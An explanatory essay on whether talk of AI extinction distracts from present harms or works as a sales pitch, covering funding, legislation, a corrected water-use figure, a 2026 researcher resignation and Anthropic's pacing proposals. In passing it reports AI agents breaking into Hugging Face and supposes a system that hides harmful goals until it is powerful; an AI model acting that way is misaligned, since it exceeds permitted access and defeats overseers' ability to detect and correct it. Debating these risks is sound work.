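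Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, all gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the extinction warnings. Journalists who report a warning usually want someone to dispute it, so the warnings probably helped make the critics famous. But critics who go on television to dispute extinction have less time there to discuss present harms, such as those caused by welfare software.

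Later data suggest that extinction never held the public's interest for long. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the statement of May 2023 and the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero through two years of warnings about extinction. They rose only in late August 2025, in response to newspaper reports of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, and of his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI.

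Autumn 2026 was a harder test. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines that September, and Brian Merchant complained that the extinction story was winning. Two months later, American voters still passed almost every measure to restrict data centers. If fear of extinction had crowded out worries about electricity bills and water, we would expect more of these measures to have failed. Even more might have passed without the headlines, but only a few failed.

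### Money and talent

Grants to AI ethics organizations grew after 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture.

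AI safety research has received much more from a single donor. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. But this gap in funding counts as distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

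Scott Alexander argued in 2021 that worrying about long-term AI risk does not draw attention from present harms. He was replying to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who had written in the Washington Post that people should worry less about superintelligence and more about what AI was already doing to jobs. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander wrote that money for long-term AI research came from people like Elon Musk and from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. He argued that neither would turn to algorithmic bias if they lost interest in AI. He joked that Musk might dig a tunnel through the moon, and thought the fund would probably pay for work on pandemics or nuclear war.

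This argument is convincing about private donors, but governments have no prior commitment to preventing extinction. In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became its AI Safety Institute. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Britain, had a budget of about £17 million a year for all its work. Ministers could have given it some of the £100 million to investigate biased software. However, the commission's budget had barely changed for years, so fear of extinction wasn't the reason it was small.

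Talent is also easier to divert than a donor's fortune. A computer science student who joins an alignment team can't spend the same years auditing software that decides who gets welfare. *Big bang, low bar*, a defense of taking extinction risk seriously, quotes a 2023 Washington Post article about how the subject had taken hold at universities like Stanford. In 2025 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organization, decided to put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of AGI. That decision mostly displaces the causes it used to promote alongside AI, such as pandemics and global poverty. Many of the students would otherwise have gone to an AI company or a trading firm, and relatively few would have become auditors.

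### Laws

Buolamwini said in October 2023 that dismissing existing harms as less important shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Distraction is most plausible in legislatures, because committee and floor time are limited.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

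1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets executives dominate debates about policy.
3. It helps companies steer public discussion toward the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

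Their evidence that governments still act on present harms is quite strong. President Biden's order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In a single month of 2024, Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk.

Legislators have continued to act mostly on present harms, because they find it much easier to act on a harm that has already happened to a constituent. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, and few concerned extinction. In May of that year Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence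 has not become law.

The two causes have also helped each other. In mid-2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have blocked laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Child safety groups, musicians, AI ethics scholars and people worried about extinction all objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had worried about both public opinion and the coalitions that lobby for laws. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had repeatedly benefited from each other, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

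The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects tied to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling bias and misinformation. That is a fair division of labour for one conference, since a rogue AI would threaten every country, while bias in the British welfare system mainly affects Britain. But in February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An official body had dropped a present harm to concentrate on more dramatic dangers. However, the government's stated reasons were crime and national security, so fear of extinction can explain the change only in part.

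*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article adds that both sides of this argument neglect poorer countries. It doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank it first, and mentions the disinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before chatbots existed. The review of research on anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who describe a "visibility gap" around documented harms in influential plans for governing AI.

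Loi and colleagues describe how money might have won political attention. Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that placed Max Katz, a technology expert, in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's discussions of AI policy. The fellowship shows access to politicians, but the results of those discussions don't look much like distraction from present harms. The senators held nine forums in late 2023, and only one was about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. The plan the senators published in May 2024 mostly asked for more money for AI research. It disappointed critics who wanted rules against present harms, and offered little to people worried about extinction.

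### Whether worries have to compete

Alexander's reply to Acemoglu also questioned whether worries compete at all. He made up parallel arguments that he thought nobody would make, such as that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police who fake evidence, or stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia. He used terms from economics to explain why. Two worries can be complements, like the two kinds of police abuse, where concern about one makes people more receptive to the other. They can also be unrelated, or they can be substitutes, where more concern about one means less about the other. He found it suspicious that present and future AI risks are almost the only worries anyone treats as substitutes.

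People do tell others to worry about one problem instead of another. Early in 2020, many commentators told readers to worry about the flu instead of the new coronavirus. Effective altruists have built a movement on such comparisons, asking donors to buy malaria nets instead of giving to a local hospital. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can hardly object when Acemoglu asks whether superintelligence is the best use of someone's concern.

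In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander called short-term and long-term AI problems "naturally aligned" and said there was no need to put down one to hold up the other. But he admitted that he tends to put down research on present-day AI risks himself, because he doesn't find it convincing. He stressed that this was his own bad opinion and that people who represent the field keep offering alliances. Even so, his admission supports Raji's complaint about people with money and influence who treat her subject as trivial, and it shows that the two groups compete for respect even if their concerns may not inherently conflict.

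Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a weekly review of AI news, sees the two worries as complementary. He thinks that explaining a new danger from AI will rarely make people less worried about the old ones, and that most measures against one kind of danger either help with the other or don't affect it. He called the result of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments "rather definitive", which is an overstatement because their figures are mixed.

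He accepts that attention is sometimes limited, especially in politics. One of his examples is an opponent who hears five arguments, attacks the weakest and ignores the other four. This gives campaigners on present harms a sensible reason to avoid talking about extinction. If a senator thinks superintelligence is silly, someone who mentions it alongside biased hiring software may lose both arguments. Mowshowitz believes that campaigns on present harms have damaged the case about extinction more than the reverse. He says that Trump's officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, and so stopped listening to people worried about extinction.

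That is also a distraction claim, with the roles reversed. Another rationalist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Hoes and Gilardi didn't report whether reading about immediate harms makes people worry less about extinction. Rationalists who want evidence before believing Whittaker should hold Yudkowsky to the same standard.

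Loi and colleagues have a subtler objection to the idea that work on present harms and work on future harms complement each other. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this stops being true when people give extinction the weight that longtermists do. Longtermists count so many future lives that the risk of extinction outweighs any harm from biased software, so anyone who accepts the count will nearly always give their next dollar to preventing extinction. Loi and colleagues say that one framework is "designed to override the other". They add that human rights don't fit into such sums, because a violation of someone's dignity and a death aren't different amounts of the same thing.

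The objection works against strict longtermists, but few people hold that view strictly. Open Philanthropy divided its money among causes because it wasn't sure which moral view was right, and it kept paying for malaria nets. Geoffrey Hinton and Sanders worry about extinction because they think it could happen to people now alive. They can put a high value on preventing it and still care about other problems. Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations could leave democracies too weak to cooperate against any great danger. A longtermist who found this plausible would have a reason to protect rights today.

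Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about biased systems may want a company to focus on removing prejudice from the training data, which may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. A safety team with ten engineers has to choose what to work on. These are ordinary budget disputes, and a company can settle most of them by hiring more engineers.

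The researcher who collected the figures on searches and grants came to think that the whole argument about distraction was a mistake. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would deserve a great deal of attention even if it drew some away from other causes, while a tiny chance would deserve none even if it drew nothing away. People who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. The researcher also complained that AI ethics scholars seldom say how large present harms are and tend to tell a vivid story instead of giving a number.

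### How large the present harms are

Scholars have measured some present harms, and few estimates of the chance of extinction rest on evidence as solid. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and health researcher, and three colleagues published a study in Science of software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help. The software treated past spending on a patient as a measure of illness, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The researchers found that removing this bias would have raised the share of Black patients picked for help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

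Other figures have been badly wrong, and the best-known is about water. *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, where residents had fought the plan during a long drought. Hao wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 people.

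Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, showed that this couldn't be right. Hao had put the town's consumption in 2019 at 5,097,946 liters. Divided among 88,000 people, that is

5,097,946 / (88,000 × 365) ≈ 0.16 liters

per person per day, which is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. He guessed that somebody had mistaken cubic meters for liters. A cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the town really used about a thousand times as much.

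Hao (2025) thanked him and confirmed the mistake. A Chilean government document had labelled its figures as liters when they were cubic meters, and she took responsibility for not checking whether they made sense. Google had told the government that the data center could use 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. The corrected comparison is

5.33 billion / 5.10 billion ≈ 1.05

so the book now says that the data center could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. Masley thinks this is still too high, because 169 liters a second was the most that Google could draw. A Google data center in Oregon with a similar limit uses about a fifth of it, which would make the Chilean one's use about 0.22 times the town's. Hao kept the higher figure because experts don't agree on what discount to apply, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon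 did in Spain. Her wording, "could use", is accurate, but readers would learn more from seeing both numbers.

Hao also corrected a second passage, which said that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study she relied on, that was the amount that data centers and the power plants supplying them would withdraw. Power plants return most of the water they take, and by the study's estimate only about a tenth of the total would evaporate. She changed the word to "use" and explained that the figure includes water for generating electricity. Masley praised her for being direct and for correcting both errors. His own post contains a smaller error, converting 3.8 million liters a day to 1.77 billion liters a year instead of 1.39 billion.

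Masley ran an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C. when he found the mistake, and he argues more broadly that concern about AI's water use is misplaced. Willison (2025) quotes his estimate that all American data centers, most of which serve the ordinary internet, accounted for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. Experts who spoke to WIRED (2025) agreed that the public often exaggerates the problem, but one of them, Fengqi You of Cornell University, said that new data centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. A national average doesn't show the effect on a town in its fifteenth year of drought. Google halted the Cerrillos project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

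Such mistakes can also distract people from one present harm by drawing their attention to another. Someone who feels guilty about the water behind each chatbot reply may never ask about the gas plant that powers the data center, or what the company pays the people who label its data. But these mistakes can be corrected. Masley found Hao's error with a calculator and a public document, and Hao fixed it within weeks. Nobody could check Hinton's 10 percent that way. People can also exaggerate a correction when they repeat it. When Masley appeared on a Carnegie Endowment podcast in July 2026, the program's introduction said that a bestselling book had overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times", although the book had made that mistake about one proposed data center and one town.

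## Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

Many critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also think it makes AI companies look powerful, which helps them raise money, win customers and get the laws they want. The usual word for this is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

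Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists who believed a company's boasts of enormous change and predicted that the change would be terrible. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw repeats an example from the novelist Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is astonishingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow calls Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds has accepted the boast and repeated it. Vice applied Vinsel's word, "criti-hype", to AI in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

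Warnings that AI could cause human extinction often come from the people who sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how these warnings could help them. If a technology is powerful enough to end civilization, it should also be able to handle routine office work, and investors paying the highest prices in history want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. The warnings also make a company look good, because if someone is bound to build the technology, customers and governments may prefer a builder who worries about the danger.

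The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The excuse does sound absurd coming from Ford. But such a warning would ruin Ford because drivers could avoid the danger by buying another make. It might not hurt an AI company, because customers who cancelled their subscriptions would still face the risk of extinction.

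### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

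Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

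More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed more than the argument had, since most Americans had turned against data centers that spring. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right or whether anyone organized a campaign.

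Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he wrote that companies had to slow improvements to their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an agreement that included China, but he didn't ask for a halt.

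Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed confidentially at the start of June. In The New Republic, Jason Linkins cited a forecast that the company would be worth $2 trillion and called this a curious time for Anthropic's staff to be talking up what their technology could destroy.

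### Seymour's reading

The Marxist writer Richard Seymour made the fullest case that the warnings are a sales pitch in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published in Jacobin on September 16, 2026. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith", but he thinks they are mistaken, partly because he believes language models have no goals of their own. He is more interested in how their belief helps their employers.

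His best point explains why people would keep building something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification," he writes. They reason that if conscientious people don't build AI with proper constraints, someone else will build it without those constraints, so they can treat every new reason for fear as a reason to work faster.

A republished version, *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), adds that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and cites internal reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion. Seymour also argues that OpenAI can't have been unhappy with the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in, which made its models look formidable. But the coverage also led members of both parties in Congress to draw up the Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous systems.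 According to Internazionale's Italian summary, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour concludes that baseless threats divert both opposition and regulation.

The right-wing news site Breitbart made the same charge, while some on the left were coming to reject it. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that Bernie Sanders had probably done more than anybody to persuade people on the left that the risk wasn't a marketing tactic. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for the myth of its own genius, but adds that the industry now seems to believe the myth.

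People who call the warnings a sales pitch may mean any of these:

- The speakers don't believe what they say.
- The warnings bring in money, whatever the speakers believe.
- The warnings help the companies get laws that suit them.

Seymour drops the claim about belief and relies on the claim about money. Merchant expected the companies to benefit from the extinction story, but was thinking more of political benefits than financial ones.

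### Whether the speakers mean it

The fear that AI could cause extinction is older than the companies now building it. Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous AI in the early 2000s, and OpenAI's founders cited the danger as a reason for starting it in 2015. That May, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in a private email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no product or shares to sell when he wrote it, so it is better evidence of his views than anything he has said in public since. It is also an early example of the reasoning Seymour describes.

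Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. That work was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he co-wrote at Google. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases. The paper shows that he has long been interested in how AI goes wrong, but not that he feared extinction then.

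Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months, and that staff have to stay for six before any of their shares become theirs. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he might gain if fear raised the value of the whole industry, but telling 100 million people that OpenAI is gambling with their lives would be a strange way to raise the value of that stake. His resignation is good evidence that he means what he says. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but his resignation is very little evidence of wrongdoing, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors.

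Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop.

People who stay are harder to judge. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially approved but gives no evidence, and Stanciuc calls it unprompted. It would make an odd advertisement, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and Hubinger had just said it had no plan. Firms that lie about dangerous products usually understate the danger, as cigarette makers did for decades about cancer.

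Sincere people can still believe what suits them. Suppose that the chance of extinction would be 12 percent if Anthropic closed. Its safety research might lower that by 3 points, and its competition might make the other companies hurry, adding 4:

12 − 3 + 4 = 13 percent

On these invented figures, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, but if the 3 and the 4 were swapped, it would make the world safer. The people who estimate both numbers have jobs that depend on the answer. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", meaning that Anthropic's good practices push rivals to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence also pushes rivals to race. This seems to be the strongest form of Seymour's complaint, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

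### Whether the warnings bring in money

In theory a warning of extinction could cost a company nothing with investors. Suppose that a share will be worth $200 next year and the same money in a bank would be worth $110. Now add a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, which makes both worthless:

0.9 × $200 = $180

0.9 × $110 = $99

The share is still about 1.8 times as good as the bank, so a selfish investor can ignore the danger. If the warning also makes the technology seem more powerful, the $200 goes up. But the warning might lower the share price by making strict laws more likely.

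The valuations seem to fit Seymour's reading at first. In 2025 Anthropic was worth $61 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), so his figure of $965 billion is almost sixteen times higher. But revenue grew even faster for much of that time. In March 2025 it was running at $1.4 billion a year. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it reported about $14 billion a year and investors valued it at $380 billion. The price of each dollar of revenue went from

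61 / 1.4 ≈ $44

to

380 / 14 ≈ $27

This ratio often falls as a company grows, so the fall doesn't prove that fear added nothing, but it does mean that sales alone can explain the rise. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that build its models into their own products, and a business that pays for code can see whether it works.

Advertising is a more direct test, because companies choose what to put in it. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organizes a book club and writes a child's fan letter. He still considers talk of doom part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but his research suggests that companies leave extinction out of their consumer advertising.

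Warnings that a model has a particular ability probably do help sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic said its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to find holes in their own software. Coxon's post also read a little like advertising. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". But a customer learns nothing about what this year's model can do from a bare estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

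Several critics point to the timing of the warnings. The New Republic cites a pattern of AI executives issuing an ominous warning and then raising enormous sums. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, lists the dates for 2026. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay, and published his next essay on the subject eleven days after its shares began trading. The programmer admits having no proof that anyone planned this.

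Coincidence could explain much of it. If a company has ten product launches or financing events a year, spread out evenly, and a critic counts any warning within ten days of one on either side, the suspicious periods cover

10 × 21 / 365 ≈ 58 percent

of the year. More than half of all warnings would look well timed even if their authors had picked the dates at random.

Share prices could give better evidence, but Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19. They rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, early on November 30, when the company announced a delay to its next model (Reuters, cited in Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The programmer at Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The programmer concludes only that investors didn't treat the delay as a cost. That conclusion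 is fair, but one morning of trading can't support much more.

Fear can also cost companies money. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. This opposition came before Coxon resigned and probably had little to do with fear of extinction. But a company that needs permits from hundreds of towns has little reason to want their residents more frightened. It is plausible that the warnings make companies money overall, but nobody has measured this.

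### What the companies ask for in law

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". China's Global Times described Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to build "regulatory monopolies".

The suspicion rests on the fixed costs of regulation. If a safety law costs every company $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.2 percent of it, while one with $500 million loses 20 percent, so the big company might welcome the law. However, the rules Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm wouldn't pay until it could afford to train a leading model. The rules would mostly burden a wealthy challenger trying to catch up.

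OpenAI's record supports a simpler criticism, that the company has tended to support regulation in general but resist specific measures. This looks more like an effort to avoid a law than to use fear to write one. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In 2024 the company fought California's SB 1047. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights state regulation of AI. On November 30, 2026, he and Altman signed a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

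Anthropic's record is mixed. It objected to the first version of California's SB 1047, partly because the bill would have let the state act before any harm occurred, but decided after amendments that it would probably do more good than harm. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a weaker California law. Amodei also argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, when staying quiet would have been easier for a company that dislikes regulation.

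The most damaging document is a draft federal bill. Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing it to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would undo parts of SB 53. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to change the language about state laws.

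In his November essay, Amodei called for much stronger rules that would let the government block dangerous models, leave states free to go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed about the states and liability. The programmer at Tech Trenches trusts the private draft more than the public essay as a guide to what Anthropic wants. The company may instead have changed its position because of the criticism. Even so, the draft didn't match Anthropic's own warnings. Under the draft, the government would have had no grounds to stop a system that hides its bad goals until it is powerful, because such a system doesn't look like an imminent risk.

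Outsiders also depend on the companies for the evidence. In autumn 2026, four researchers from the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This finding best supports Amodei's claim that companies need a speed limit, but it would also appeal to investors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. Companies still decide how much METR may see.

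If the warnings were meant to produce laws that suit the AI companies, they haven't worked so far. Trump rejected the slowdown, and the September panic gave new momentum to Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which would outlaw what the companies are trying to build. Amodei's request for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China is the proposal that best fits the self-interest theory, because it would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

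### The six-week delay

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company says it moved more than 100 people from work on capabilities to alignment and security. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

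Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's figures, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give others for the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | Lifland (median) | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | no estimate |
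| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of figures come from the same model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A wait also has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but even 126 days is at most about a third of that time.

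The programmer at Tech Trenches objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The company had also disclosed the delay in October as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, before it was presented in November as an example of leadership on safety. The programmer concedes that the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there can bring legal trouble. But Anthropic still began selling its newest models on November 9, ten days before its shares went on sale.

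People who share the fear of extinction were nearly as critical. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

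The delay is therefore weak evidence about motives. A frightened company that thinks it must not fall behind would choose a small step that sacrificed little, and so would a company that only wanted to look responsible.

### Evidence that could settle it

Private documents would be the best evidence of whether AI executives believe their own warnings. Lawsuits eventually produced memos in which tobacco executives acknowledged what they denied in public. If the sceptics are right about AI, there should be messages in which executives dismiss the danger they describe to senators. The 2015 email suggests sincere concern, but it is old and comes from only one company.

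A delay is better evidence of sincerity when the company loses more by it. Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and gave up much of a several-month lead. That is better evidence than the six weeks, although the company also got a great deal of publicity from it. The evidence would be clearer if Anthropic kept a finished model off the market while a rival sold a better one, and outside evaluators could confirm the dates, because a company that cared only about sales would quickly release its model in that situation.

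Testing the effect on share prices will take patience. Suppose that Anthropic's shares typically move 5 percent in a day for unrelated reasons, and that a warning about extinction adds 1 percent on average. After 100 warnings, the uncertainty in the average would be

5 / √100 = 0.5 percent

so an effect of 1 percent would only just stand out. Researchers would have to leave out days with other large news, and keep warnings about extinction apart from announcements about what a model can do. They should also include warnings from outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton. If Vinsel's idea is right, those should raise the price too.

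The legal question may be the first that anyone can answer. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit in his November essay. Once someone in Congress introduces a bill, reporters can compare the amendments Anthropic's lobbyists request with the essay.

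## Are AI systems capable of what is feared?

Warnings about AI would be unfounded, even if sincere, if AI systems could never do what is feared, and many left-wing critics think they can't. Some argue that a chatbot predicts words without understanding any of them. Richard Seymour argues that it has no goals of its own to pursue against anyone. Both arguments are inferences from how the systems work to what they can do, and the events of 2026 tested that reasoning.

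### Parrots and autocomplete

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means based on chance) in a 2021 paper. They argued that a language model joins words according to how they combine in its training text, and that readers supply the meaning because they are used to sentences coming from people. By Transformer's count, the paper has about 8,000 citations.

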